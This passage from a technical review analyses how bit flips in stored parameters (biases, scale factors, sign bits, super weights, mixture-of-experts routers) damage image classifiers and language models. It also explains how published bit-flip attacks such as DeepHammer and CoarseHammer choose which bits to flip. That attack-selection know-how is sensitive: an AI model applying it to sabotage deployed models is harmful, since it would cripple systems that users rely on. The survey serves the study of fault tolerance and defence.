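The driving network has similar parameters in its batch normalization layers, which multiply each channel by a stored weight, $\gamma$. These weights were the most sensitive kind of parameter in the floating-point version. Most of them lie between 0.1 and 2. If $\gamma$ is between 1 and 2, flipping its top exponent bit produces NaN, which spreads through the network and ruins the whole output. Hong and colleagues found that flips in the stored mean and variance of such layers did negligible damage, so a result for one normalization parameter doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

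Quantized networks usually remove $\gamma$ by merging the normalization into the preceding layer. With a stored mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and offset $\beta$, that layer's new weights and bias are

$$\hat w = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\, w, \qquad \hat b = \frac{\gamma\,(b-\mu)}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

In the floating-point driving network, merging removed the most sensitive parameters and reduced the errors from weight flips, but it increased the errors from bias flips. Before merging, all 32 biases in the first layer were between −1 and 1, but afterward 17 of them were outside that range. A merged bias with a magnitude between 1 and 2 becomes NaN when its top exponent bit is flipped, just as $\gamma$ did.

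### Scale factors and seeds

Other stored values affect many weights at once. In the scheme that Bacellar and colleagues analyse, one scale factor $S$ and one zero-point $Z$ serve a whole layer, and each neuron computes

$$y_k = S \sum_i x_i\,(w_{ik} - Z) .$$

An error of $\delta$ in one weight changes one neuron's sum by $S\delta x_i$, while the same error in the zero-point changes every sum in the layer by $-S\delta\sum_i x_i$. With 100 inputs of 1 each, an error of 10 steps in a weight moves one neuron's sum by 10 steps, and an error of 10 steps in the zero-point moves every neuron's sum by 1,000 steps.

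Whether this changes the prediction depends on the layer. In the output layer, a zero-point error shifts all the scores equally, so the margins between them stay the same. An error that multiplies $S$ by a positive factor also keeps the scores in the same order if they all share that scale and the biases are scaled with them. Faults in these shared values therefore matter mainly in hidden layers, or where each output has its own scale.

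In the earlier worked example, the input (1, 0) gives hidden values of 1 and 0, and class A beats class B by 3 to 2, with 1 of B's points coming from its output bias. If a fault in the hidden layer's scale factor makes the hidden values 256 times smaller, A scores 0.012 and B scores 1.004. The output biases now decide the result, so B wins on all four possible inputs. If the fault makes the hidden values 256 times larger, A still wins, by 768 to 257. So in a scale factor, flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can do more harm than flipping one from 0 to 1, which is the reverse of the pattern for ordinary floating-point weights. In a real int8 network, an increase can also do harm, because many hidden values would reach the top of the int8 range and become indistinguishable.

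Abumandour and colleagues cite an experiment on an FPGA accelerator in which flipping one bit in a layer's scale factor made a quantized network fail. But a flipped bit in a scale factor can change many weights and do little damage. Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, tested single flips in one block of 16.8 million weights in Llama-3-8B. In one format, each group of 128 four-bit weights shares a scale factor. Flipping an exponent bit of one scale factor changed 70 weights (the other 58 were presumably zero, so scaling didn't affect them), but perplexity rose by only 0.06%.

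Another format, SeedLM, stores each group of eight weights as a 16-bit seed and a few coefficients. The seed starts a pseudo-random number generator, and the coefficients turn its output into weights. A bit flip in the seed changed all eight weights but raised perplexity only from 6.90 to 6.91. The generator's output always lies between −1 and 1, and the coefficients stayed correct, so the new weights couldn't be unusually large. The flip in the scale factor was also mild. It multiplied or divided the weights by 16, whereas a flip in the top exponent bit could have multiplied them by 65,536.

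Ren and colleagues also report 7.3 million and 16.8 million changed weights for two formats whose seed blocks vary in length. They got these figures by replacing blocks of weights to simulate a decoder reading from the wrong position, and did not show that one real bit flip would have the same effect.

### Damage per flip and the chance of a hit

A random flip seldom lands in a bias or another high-precision parameter. In the six image and audio networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, int8 tensors hold 90.3 to 99.8% of the parameter bits. At 99.8%, 32 random flips would hit a high-precision tensor in only about one trial in sixteen. When the researchers spread up to 64 flips over all the parameter bits, median accuracy hardly changed in most of the models. The exception among the smaller networks was the speech recogniser, which keeps 9.7% of its bits in int32 tensors and fell to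 random-guess accuracy in 33.4% of runs.

The language models fell to random-guess accuracy in up to 12.5% of runs with random flips, more often than their normalization weights can explain. The high-precision tensors hold less than 0.04% of the bits, so 64 random flips would hit them in fewer than 3% of runs. Scale factors are a more likely cause. Their format stores an FP16 scale for every 32 int8 weights, so one bit in 272 is the top exponent bit of a scale, and 64 random flips would hit at least one of those bits in about a fifth of runs.

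Rare bias faults can still cause most of the average damage. If biases hold 0.2% of a network's bits, they contribute more to the average squared error than the weights do once a bias flip causes about 500 times as much squared error as a weight flip. That ratio is well within the measured range of 65 to 12,000. Most random faults would still do little damage, and a typical test could miss the harmful ones.

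For accidental faults, the number of bit flips also matters. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues assume 20 FIT (failures per billion hours) per megabit and calculate five flips an hour for the full int8 network. The correct figure should be five per million hours, or about one every 23 years. The version with 99% fewer parameters was more fragile per flip, but it would have about a hundredth as many flips.

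## Which layers and weights matter most in deep networks and language models

In a network with one hidden layer, an error in a first-layer weight can reach every output score, while an error in a second-layer weight changes only one. Modern image classifiers and language models have dozens of layers, so most of their weights fit neither description. The arithmetic carries over, though. If a fault changes a weight by $\delta$ and the weight's input is $x$, the neuron's sum still changes by $\delta x$. For a small error, the margin over a rival class then changes by about

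$$\Delta m_r \approx g\,\delta\,x ,$$

where $g$ is the rate at which the margin changes with that neuron's sum. For a second-layer weight, $g$ is 1 or −1 if the weight leads to one of the two classes. For an active hidden neuron in the small network, it is the difference between the neuron's weights to those classes. In a deep network, $g$ depends on every layer that follows, and the effect of depth is a question about its size.

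### Two arguments about depth

An error in an early layer passes through more of the network. If each of 20 later layers enlarges the error by a factor of 1.2, it is 38 times as large when it reaches the output scores. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, also use each early weight many times. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. ResNet-50 applies each of its first-layer kernels at 12,544 positions, so one wrong weight there corrupts a whole map of features.

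The same 20 layers could also shrink the error. If each multiplied it by 0.8, only about 1% would remain. Each ReLU along the way could also mask the error, as could each neuron that gives the affected value little weight. An error in a late layer passes through few layers that could shrink or mask it, but it also affects less of the network. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a wrong last-layer weight changes only one of the 1,000 scores, and the damage is large only if the network starts picking that class for images that belong to other classes.

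Theory doesn't settle which layers matter most. The standard bound on an error's growth is the product of the largest factors by which each later layer could enlarge it, and a real error may grow far less. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* cites this bound as motivation for attacking early layers and relies on experiments for support.

### Sign flips in image classifiers

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv flipped the signs of weights in 48 ImageNet classifiers. Even 100,000 random flips usually did little, although 16 of the networks lost at least half their accuracy at that number. Flipping ten large weights in the first ten layers did far more damage. With these flips, or with a slightly more elaborate choice of weights, 43 of the 48 networks lost more than 60% of their original accuracy.

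Large weights may be especially vulnerable to sign flips because flipping the sign of a weight $w$ changes it by $2|w|$. In a trained network the gradient is close to zero, so the error on the training task rises by roughly $2w^2H$, where $H$ measures how sharply that error curves as the weight changes. If $H$ is similar for all the weights in a layer, the weight with the largest magnitude is the most sensitive to a sign flip. However, the approximation is meant for small changes, and $H$ may differ between layers.

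In most of the 48 networks, the largest weights are in the early layers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a weight's size from that of its depth. ShuffleNetV2 helps separate the two effects because its largest weights are in late layers. The table shows how much of its original accuracy ShuffleNetV2 lost when bits were flipped in the largest weights within the listed layers.

| Layers open to flips | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 5 flips |
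|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.24% | 0.39% |
| First ten | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| First two | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| First only | 59.5% | 53.7% | 82.4% | 88.5% |
| Last ten | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Last five | 0.03% | 0.19% | 0.46% | 1.14% |

A single flip in the early layers cut accuracy from 69.4% to about 4%, while flipping larger weights near the end had almost no effect. The worst single flip was apparently in the second layer, because allowing flips there raised the accuracy loss from 59.5% to 93.9%, and allowing them in eight more layers didn't change it.

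Part of the apparent depth effect may come from the number of inputs to each neuron. A first-layer neuron in ShuffleNetV2 sums 27 products and a last-layer neuron sums 1,024, so one wrong weight affects a much larger share of the first-layer neuron's sum.

Flipping the sign of one weight can ruin a kernel in an early layer. Suppose a simplified edge detector has weights 1 and −1 for two neighbouring pixels. On a plain area where both pixels are 0.8, it outputs zero. If a fault turns the −1 into 1, the output becomes 1.6, and the kernel responds to brightness instead of edges. Flipping the other sign as well restores an edge detector, with the direction reversed. Galil and colleagues saw similar cancellation in MobileNetV3-Large, which lost 81% of its accuracy after two flips. A third flip in a kernel that already had one reduced the accuracy loss to 47%, whereas a third flip in a different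 kernel raised it to 94%.

A sign flip can also disrupt object detection. Mask R-CNN, which finds and outlines objects, uses a ResNet to extract features and separate layers to make predictions. One sign flip in the ResNet reduced the model's average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.38 to 0.01.

Hong and colleagues found that no single sign flip did serious damage, but they tested sign bits only in the digit classifiers. In the networks for larger photographs, they flipped only exponent bits, so their finding does not necessarily contradict these results. Even among ImageNet classifiers, the effect of one sign flip in a large early weight varies widely. One version of ConvNeXt lost 0.7% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 lost 6.7%, both below the 10% threshold that Hong and colleagues used. Choosing the weight by gradients on one random input, as well as by size and depth,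 identified a much more vulnerable weight in ResNet-50, where a single flip removed 99.4% of the network's accuracy.

Sign flips did more harm than flips of the top exponent bit in several of these networks, including VGG-11, though the reverse was true for ResNet-18. The floating-point format may explain why sign flips can do more harm. If a weight has a magnitude of 2 or more, its top exponent bit is already 1, and flipping that bit shrinks the weight to almost zero. A sign flip changes the same weight by about twice as much.

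### Random flips in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which expands the token's list of values and then compresses it with a layer called the down-projection. The block adds its results to the values it received, so an error can travel along this running sum to the end of the model even if no later block amplifies it.

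Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts. If $p_n$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n\Big) .$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, the same as picking at random from ten equally likely tokens.

The five failed runs on OPT-125M mentioned earlier came from a larger scan in *Rotated Robustness*. Liu and Chen ran 500 trials on the model with int8 weights, flipping each bit with a probability of 0.0003, and perplexity exceeded 100 in 26 trials (5.2%). The layers they tested have about 85 million weights, so each trial contained roughly 200,000 flips. The model usually withstood that many, which makes the failures more surprising.

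Liu and Chen then replayed the flips from some of the trials in which the model failed, using smaller and smaller groups. They found individual bits that could cause the collapse alone, which they call single points of failure. If each failure came from just one such bit, the failure rate implies that the model has about 180 of them among its 680 million bits, and a random flip would hit one about once in four million tries.

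The faults Liu and Chen traced were all in weights that take their input from channel 706 of the model's 768. As described earlier, this channel has unusually large values, which multiply any error in those weights. The example they plot is in one of the first three of the model's 12 blocks, so the error also passes through most of the model.

A large input can explain only part of this vulnerability. In that layer, channel 706 feeds 3,072 neurons through one weight each. If flipping the top bit of any one of those weights were enough to cause failure, about 60% of the trials would have failed, so most of the weights must not cause failure when flipped. One difference between them is the scale factor. Each neuron in this model has its own, and a top-bit flip changes a weight by 128 times that factor. ReLU also follows this layer in OPT models, so an error that lowers the sum can at most reduce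 the neuron's output to zero.

### Single weights that a model depends on

In several models, researchers have traced large values like those in channel 706 to individual weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that removing one weight from Llama-7B destroyed the model's ability to generate text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than that one, reduced accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. The critical weight is in an early down-projection, where it amplifies ordinary inputs into one extremely large value that later blocks depend on.

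Removing a super weight damages the model, whereas in floating-point image classifiers a fault that shrank a weight to nearly zero was almost always harmless. The faults in OPT-125M work differently, because the large value is still present but is multiplied by the wrong weight.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment. Setting the published super weights to zero raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in all five models tested, including from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. In five other models without published super weight positions, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect, which suggests that large size alone does not make a weight a super weight.

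The 2024 paper describes super weights as always being in an early layer. The positions listed on Apple's page *The Super Weight* mostly support this. Most are in layers 1 to 4, counting from zero, but the list also includes layer 10 in Llama-30B and layers 7 and 24 in OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. The list doesn't show how much damage removing each of OLMo-7B's four listed weights alone would do.

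### Whether the vulnerable positions stay the same

In the small networks discussed earlier, a weight could tolerate any error on one input and be vulnerable on the next. Which weights are super weights depends much less on the input. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 texts through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. The same nine positions, spread over layers 1 to 12 of 16, appeared for every text. The next most consistent position appeared for only 63% of them.

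Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, looked for vulnerable weights using four public datasets and found nearly the same ones each time. In Llama-2-13B, some datasets revealed a few extra weights, but the top two never changed. In Llama-2-7B, the second layer altered the spread of the internal values most, and Apple's list puts that model's super weight in the same layer. The damage carried over to other tasks; for example, flipping bits at positions found with school science questions also ruined text prediction. In the 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B, one flip raised perplexity from 13.8 to 665, while in Mistral-7B it took 24 flips to raise perplexity from 13.8 to 139.

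This makes sense if the cause is a channel whose values are large on almost every input, because a fault there would show up on ordinary images and sentences too.

Almalky and colleagues go further, arguing that an attacker needs only the model's architecture because the positions should survive further training. Their experiments compare datasets and tasks on public models, which is weaker evidence about models whose weights have changed. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. A vision-language model answers questions about images, and developers often build one around an existing language model. Wang and colleagues used each of several search methods to choose 64 bits in a language model, then flipped the bits at the same positions, one at a time, in three vision-language models built on it. The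 weights at those positions could differ from those in the original language model.

The table gives the number of bits, out of 64, that reduce accuracy by at least half. AttentionBreaker and Progressive Bit Search are published search methods that use sample text.

| Language model | Search method | In the language model | In the vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 |
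| Llama-2-7B | Progressive Bit Search | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | AttentionBreaker | 62 | 62–63 |
| Mistral-7B | Progressive Bit Search | 44 | 33–46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | AttentionBreaker | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Progressive Bit Search | 3 | 5–6 |

The Mistral results show that positions can stay vulnerable after a developer adapts the model to images. The tests probably explain why Llama-2 seems to become far more fragile. The language models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. Llama-2 starts at 47.1%, so a fault that reduces it to guessing removes only 47% of its accuracy, just under the threshold. The questions about images are open-ended, so accuracy on them can fall to zero. Faults in 61 of the 64 AttentionBreaker bits raised Llama-2's perplexity above 1,000, so the language model was already badly damaged.

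Gemma-2 resisted AttentionBreaker much better than the other two models did, though Progressive Bit Search still found a few damaging bits in it. Wang and colleagues suspect that outlier channels, a side effect of training that differs between model families, partly explain why some models are more vulnerable than others, but they didn't test this.

They also flipped bits in the largest early weights, which had worked so well on image classifiers, but only one of those 192 flips did serious damage. The number format partly explains the difference. In their int8 format, flipping the top bit of a weight stored as 127 gives −1, which nearly deletes the weight, whereas a floating-point sign flip would give −127. A top-bit flip in int8 moves any weight by 128 steps, so a large weight is no more vulnerable than a small one. *RegionAlign* (2026), another study of int8 language models, found that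 149 of the 156 flips chosen by its search hit the top bit of a weight near zero. Most weights are near zero, so this is about what would be expected if size no longer mattered.

### Routers in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each block has multiple feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small layer called the router scores every expert, and the block uses only the few with the highest scores. Mixtral uses two of eight experts per token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128.

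A mixture-of-experts design masks many faults, because an error in one expert has no direct effect on tokens routed to other experts. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) compared a mixture-of-experts version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 with the ordinary version. Random bit flips in the weights while the model read the question lowered accuracy on science questions by 0.7 percentage points in the mixture-of-experts model and 1.4 in the ordinary one. Only 20 to 30% of the experts were active during the test.

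The router is the exception because it works like a small classifier that chooses among experts instead of classes, and an error can change its choice by closing the gap between the top scores. Suppose a model uses one expert per token and the top two score 2.1 and 2.0. Raising the second score by 0.2 sends the token to a different expert. The block's output then changes by the difference between the two experts' outputs, which can be large even when the original error is small. Errors in ordinary weights don't cause this kind of jump. Huang and colleagues observed that a single error in a router could cause severe degradation, but routers hold less than 0.1% of the parameters, so random faults rarely hit them.

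Experts also specialise, so redirecting tokens can change one kind of behaviour and leave the rest mostly intact. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, found that a small set of experts is unusually active when a model ends its answer. Switching off such experts made answers many times longer, and changing a few router weights or biases had a similar effect. The text often stayed usable, so a check on accuracy alone could miss the fault.

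Well-chosen faults in a few experts can still disable a mixture-of-experts model, even though faults in inactive experts are masked. Galil and colleagues flipped two sign bits in Qwen3-30B-A3B, in the down-projections of two experts in layers 1 and 3, and its score on 50 mathematics problems fell from 78% to zero. In a related case, one exponent flip had the same result, although only 4% of tokens passed through the damaged expert. The model had used that expert while reading the problem, and attention then carried the corrupted values to later tokens, including those that did not pass through it. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* also finds that a very small group of experts plays a pivotal role in such models, so the effect of a fault in an average expert is a poor guide to the damage a fault can do in the most vulnerable one.

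### How far a rule about depth holds

In image networks, the evidence suggests that weights in early layers are the most vulnerable. The sign-flip results support this. Integer classifiers hit by electromagnetic pulses also performed worst when the pulse struck the early layers, and in the int8 driving network, the first layer was the only one where weight flips had much effect. The pattern is less clear in floating-point networks, because a single exponent error can be large enough to cause damage in almost any layer.

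Language models follow the rule less consistently. On the same 50 problems, Galil and colleagues reduced Nemotron Nano's accuracy to zero with 32 sign flips in its first five blocks, while 87 flips chosen from the whole model reduced it almost to zero. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern. Thirty flips in its first five blocks reduced its accuracy by 2.3%, while 14 flips chosen from all layers reduced it to zero. *RegionAlign* also reports successful attacks in regions from early to late layers.

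Huang and colleagues report the clearest evidence that late layers are more vulnerable. They injected single errors into the values that each block computes and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For Phi-3.5 on science questions, accuracy was 85.2% without faults, between 81.3% and 82.2% with faults in the first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% with faults in the last three. They attribute this small difference between earlier and later blocks, about one to two percentage points, to self-correction, since an early error passes through more blocks that can dampen it.

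Their test also corrupted just one computed value, while the model produced the first token of its answer, so later blocks could still use intact values from all the earlier tokens. A wrong weight instead corrupts every token that uses it, which leaves much less correct information to recover from. The results therefore don't contradict the evidence about early weights.

In the last block, errors in the down-projection's output were the most harmful. They lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8% in Phi-3.5 and from 82.1% to 72.1% in a DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggest that compressing many values into fewer concentrates the error. A simpler reason may be that the down-projection is the block's final step, so the error passes through only a normalization and the output layer before it reaches the scores.

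Other studies also disagree about which layers matter most. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) found that faults in GPT-2's early layers could do disproportionate damage in some settings, but it flipped only mantissa bits and tested only the first ten of the model's 12 layers. *MoE-Compression* (2025) examined small, bounded errors like those compression causes. Errors in the middle layers' experts did the most harm, while errors in the deepest layers sometimes improved accuracy.

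Differences in the tests make such comparisons harder. Zeroing the super weights of OLMo-7B raised its perplexity about 4,400-fold, yet its accuracy on science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Choosing the most likely of four answers is easier than writing a sentence. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models*, found more generally that a model could look resilient by its accuracy while the quality of its generated text fell, and that tasks requiring complex reasoning suffered more. A multiple-choice test could therefore make early and late layers look equally safe even when faults have left the model unable to write coherent text.

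A layer's depth is a clue to the size of $g$, but a rather unreliable one in language models. The input $x$ is easier to measure, and the large channels found in OPT-125M and the Llama models explain some of the worst cases better than layer number does. Most weights on such a channel may still be harmless, and a designer has to test them to find the ones that aren't.

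## How attackers choose which parameters to change

Anyone with a copy of a network can look for its dangerous parameters by changing them one at a time, but testing every combination of changes would take too long. The 8-bit version of ResNet-18, for example, has 93.5 million weight bits, which form more than four quadrillion pairs. Published attacks therefore use a quick estimate to choose which changes to test. The best-known estimates require the whole network, while cruder ones need only some of the weights or none.

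### The first-order estimate

Let $L$ be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, averaged over some sample inputs. If a fault changes a weight $w$ by $\delta$, then

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\delta .$$

This estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate however large $\delta$ is. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every parameter, so ranking millions of weights takes about as much computation as running the sample through the network a few times.

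The gradient alone gives the right ranking only if every fault has the same size. When a fault reverses a weight's sign or sets the weight to zero, the change $\delta$ is proportional to the weight $w$, so the right ranking is by $|w\,\partial L/\partial w|$. *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which this product worked better than the plain gradient on networks with most of their weights removed.

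Memory faults often change parameters too much for a straight-line estimate to be accurate. In the earlier worked example, eight changes of ±2 altered the prediction on the input (1, 0). Two of them increased the inactive neuron's bias and its weight from input 1. Both parameters have a gradient of zero because a tiny change leaves the neuron inactive, so a gradient ranking would put them last. The estimate can also overstate the effect of a change. It predicts twice the actual fall in A's margin when the bias of neuron 1 decreases by 2, because it ignores clipping by ReLU.

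The first-order estimate also fails when the network is very confident. On the input (0, 1), class B leads class A by 10. With two classes and a margin of $m$, the usual cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which is almost flat at $m = 10$. Raising A's output bias by 12 makes A win and increases the loss by 2.1, but the estimated increase is 0.0005. Gradients are larger on inputs that the network misclassifies or classifies by a small margin, so those inputs most affect a ranking averaged over a sample.

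### Many small changes

The gradient descent attack, which Liu and colleagues published in 2017 alongside the single bias attack, is designed to make a network assign one input to a chosen wrong class. It uses gradients to find how each weight affects the probability of that class. Changing every weight that helps would take far too many faults, so a compression step reduces the number of changes. According to *Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019), this step resets the smallest change to zero, checks that the attack still works, and repeats.

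According to the 2021 review by Dumont and colleagues, the attack needs hundreds of faults on a typical ResNet for small photographs, even after compression. Gradient descent naturally produces many small, exact changes, which are harder for a hardware attacker to make than a few large, crude ones.

### The Bit-Flip Attack

Rakin and colleagues designed their 2019 attack for quantized weights and ranked bits instead of whole weights. They treat each bit as a number that could vary smoothly between 0 and 1. For an int8 weight with scale factor $s$, the gradients of its bits are

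$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = 2^i s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \quad (i = 0,\dots,6), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_7} = -2^7 s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} .$$

The top bit, $b_7$, always has the largest gradient of the eight in magnitude, but flipping it doesn't always help the attacker. Flipping a 0 raises the estimated loss only if the bit's gradient is positive, and flipping a 1 does so only if the gradient is negative. Suppose a weight is stored as 8 with a scale of 0.02, and the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the weight. The top bit is 0, and flipping it would lower the weight by 2.56, which reduces the estimated loss. The best choice is to flip the next bit, which raises the weight by 1.28 and the estimated loss by 0.64. If the loss fell by 0.5 per unit instead, the top bit would be the best choice, with an estimated increase of 1.28.

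The attack proceeds in rounds. In each layer, it flips the bit with the largest gradient, measures the real loss on the sample, and restores the bit. It then keeps the flip from whichever layer gave the highest loss and recomputes the gradients for the next round. Measuring the loss lets the attack reject bits whose gradients overestimated the effect of a flip, but it can still miss a damaging bit whose gradient was too small for the bit to be tested.

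Rakin and colleagues cut an 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.5% to 0.1% with 13 flips chosen this way, while a hundred random flips had hardly any effect. (The 69.8% given earlier is the floating-point network's accuracy.) Thirteen is the median of five trials, each with a different random sample of 256 images. Samples of 16 images also worked. The attack doesn't need correct labels for these images because it uses the undamaged network's outputs instead.

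More weights did not protect a network. The attack on ResNet-50 needed 11 bit flips, even though ResNet-50 has more than twice as many weights as ResNet-18. Using 4 or 6 bits per weight instead of 8 made no consistent difference on small photographs, though the number of flips needed varied widely between trials, from 14 to 50 for one 4-bit network.

### Changing some answers and preserving the rest

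An attacker may want a few inputs to get wrong answers while the network works normally on everything else. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem. Take $R$ images, and let $t_i$ be the class that the attacker wants for image $x_i$. For $S$ of the images this is a chosen wrong class, and for the others it is the correct one. With $g_t(x)$ again standing for the gap by which class $t$ trails the winner, the attack looks for the set of parameter changes $\delta$ that minimizes

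$$D(\delta) + \sum_{i=1}^{R} c_i\, g_{t_i}(x_i) .$$

The gaps are computed on the altered network, and each one is zero once the network assigns the image the desired class. The constants $c_i$ set how much each image counts. $D$ measures how much the attack changes the network, either by the number of altered parameters or by the overall size of the alterations. The solution method alternates between resetting small changes to zero and following the gradient to close the gaps.

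The table shows how many parameters the method changed in each fully connected layer of a digit classifier. In these runs, the method did not have to preserve the classification of any other images.

| Layer | Parameters | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected | 205,000 | 14,016 | 40,649 | 120,597 |
| Second fully connected | 40,200 | 5,390 | 14,086 | 34,069 |
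| Last | 2,010 | 222 | 682 | 1,755 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the last layer needs the fewest changes because it acts most directly on the output. Its size may matter too, since for one image the method changed a larger share of the last layer (11%) than of the first fully connected layer (7%).

These counts show how many changes the method made, which can be far more than the network requires. Zhao and colleagues let the attacker give a parameter any value its format allows, so a large enough increase in one output bias would make the network assign a single image to any chosen class. Their method made 222 changes to do this, or two when restricted to biases. With one to four target images, the number of changes also fell as the number of digit images in the problem rose from 200 to 1,000, even though each added image adds a requirement and so can't reduce the minimum needed.

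Biases alone were enough to redirect one or two images but failed with four. The reason is that a change in the output biases shifts the scores by the same amounts on every input. Suppose image 1 must go to class $t$ and image 2 to class $u$. After the fault, $t$ has to beat $u$ on image 1 and lose to it on image 2, which is possible only if

$$y_t(x_1) - y_u(x_1) > y_t(x_2) - y_u(x_2)$$

already holds in the undamaged network. Each extra image with its own target adds more conditions of this kind, and no choice of biases can get around them.

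Attackers must change more parameters if they want to preserve the network's other answers. Changing the answer for one digit while keeping nine others correct required changing 1,026 parameters, about half of the last layer. If each parameter is a 32-bit number that takes an arbitrary new value, the attack needs many thousands of bit flips, compared with the 13 that ruined ResNet-18 altogether.

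The attack stays better hidden when it has to preserve the classifications of more images. With 16 target images and 50 images in total, accuracy on the full digit test fell from 99.5% to 29.7%, but with 1,000 in total it fell only to 96.9%. With a single target and 1,000 images in total, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on digits and 1.0 on small photographs. Zhao and colleagues put the smallest losses from the 2017 work at 3.86 and 2.35 points. When the attack changes only the last layer, it seems to be limited to about ten hidden errors, since trying to cause more did not produce many more.

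### Choosing with part of the weights or none

An attacker without sample data can't compute a useful loss. One alternative is to choose weights by size, as in the sign-flip attacks on large early weights. A 2024 attack called B3FA does this using an incomplete copy of the weights. According to Abumandour and colleagues, it fills in each missing bit so that the weight is as close to zero as possible, then picks the sign bits of the largest weights in the filters with the largest average weights. In their own tests, they gave it 90% of the weight bits, but it reduced only one of six networks, ResNet8, to random-guess accuracy, and in at most 2% of runs. The likely reason is that flipping the top bit moves every weight by the same number of steps, whatever its size, which also protected large weights in int8 language models.

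CoarseHammer, the attack that Abumandour and colleagues built on their measurements of bias flips, uses no weight values at all. It needs only the network's architecture, which shows the size and number format of each tensor. In image and audio networks, it considers the int32 tensors and ranks each one by

$$n_T = \frac{\text{number of elements in the tensor}}{\text{number of operations that read it}},$$

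with the lowest values first. A tensor of 256 numbers that eight operations read has a value of 32, so it ranks ahead of a tensor of 64 numbers that one operation reads. For language models, the attack simply uses the normalization weights and the biases in the attention parts.

When every chosen bit could flip, the median successful run needed between 2 and 4 flips on four image and audio networks. The Bit-Flip Attack needed between 6 and 19 on the same networks, even though it could read the weights. This doesn't show that gradients are a poor guide, because the Bit-Flip Attack searched among int8 weights, where no single flip can have as large an effect as flipping a high bit of an int32 bias.

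Choosing parameters by type also works on networks whose weights keep changing. Abumandour and colleagues continued to train six networks for 50 rounds and flipped up to four bits in each round. Training changed up to 40% of the int8 weights, which would make a list of exact bits out of date, but the same tensors stayed sensitive. Four of the networks fell to random-guess accuracy in every run. ResNet18 did so in 92% of runs and ResNet50 in 44%, because training repaired some of the damage between flips.

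### When most bits cannot flip

In real memory, only a small share of cells are weak enough to flip, and a given cell may flip in just one direction. The attacks described so far don't account for this limit, but *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) builds it into the search. Much like the Bit-Flip Attack, it ranks bits by gradient in each layer and tests the leading candidates. It then works down the list from the most damaging bit, skipping any that the attacker's memory can't flip in the required direction.

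DeepHammer's search found between 2 and 24 flips that reduced each of 12 combinations of network and dataset to about random-guess accuracy. MobileNet-V2 needed only two, while ResNet-18 needed 24, compared with 13 for the unrestricted Bit-Flip Attack. A test on the much smaller ResNet-20 suggests that the memory limit explains little of that difference. DeepHammer needed 21 flips there with the limit and 20 without it, while the median for the Bit-Flip Attack on an 8-bit ResNet-20 was 10. Most of the gap between the two papers must have another cause, perhaps the way each group trained its networks.

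The memory that Yao and colleagues used had about 600,000 known weak cells. To imitate better memory, they repeated the search with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of those cells. At 0.1%, the attack still succeeded against AlexNet and VGG-11 but failed against VGG-16 and ResNet-20. At 1%, it reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 15.75%, slightly above the attacker's goal of 10%. ResNet-20's small size protects it because the search allows only one flip in each 4-kilobyte block of memory. The network's weights fill about 66 blocks, compared with roughly 34,000 for VGG-16, so the attacker may find no weak cell under any of the best bits to flip.

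The chosen bits fit the gradient formula. In the shortest list for VGG-16, 12 of the 13 flips are at the same position within their byte, presumably the top bit. More than 70% of the flips in the VGG-16 lists turn a 1 into a 0, whereas the harmful direction for floating-point weights is 0 to 1. Yao and colleagues say this is because most weights are zero and the nonzero ones matter more. ReLU may also contribute, because clearing the top bit turns a small negative weight into a large positive one, and the next ReLU lets the resulting positive error through.

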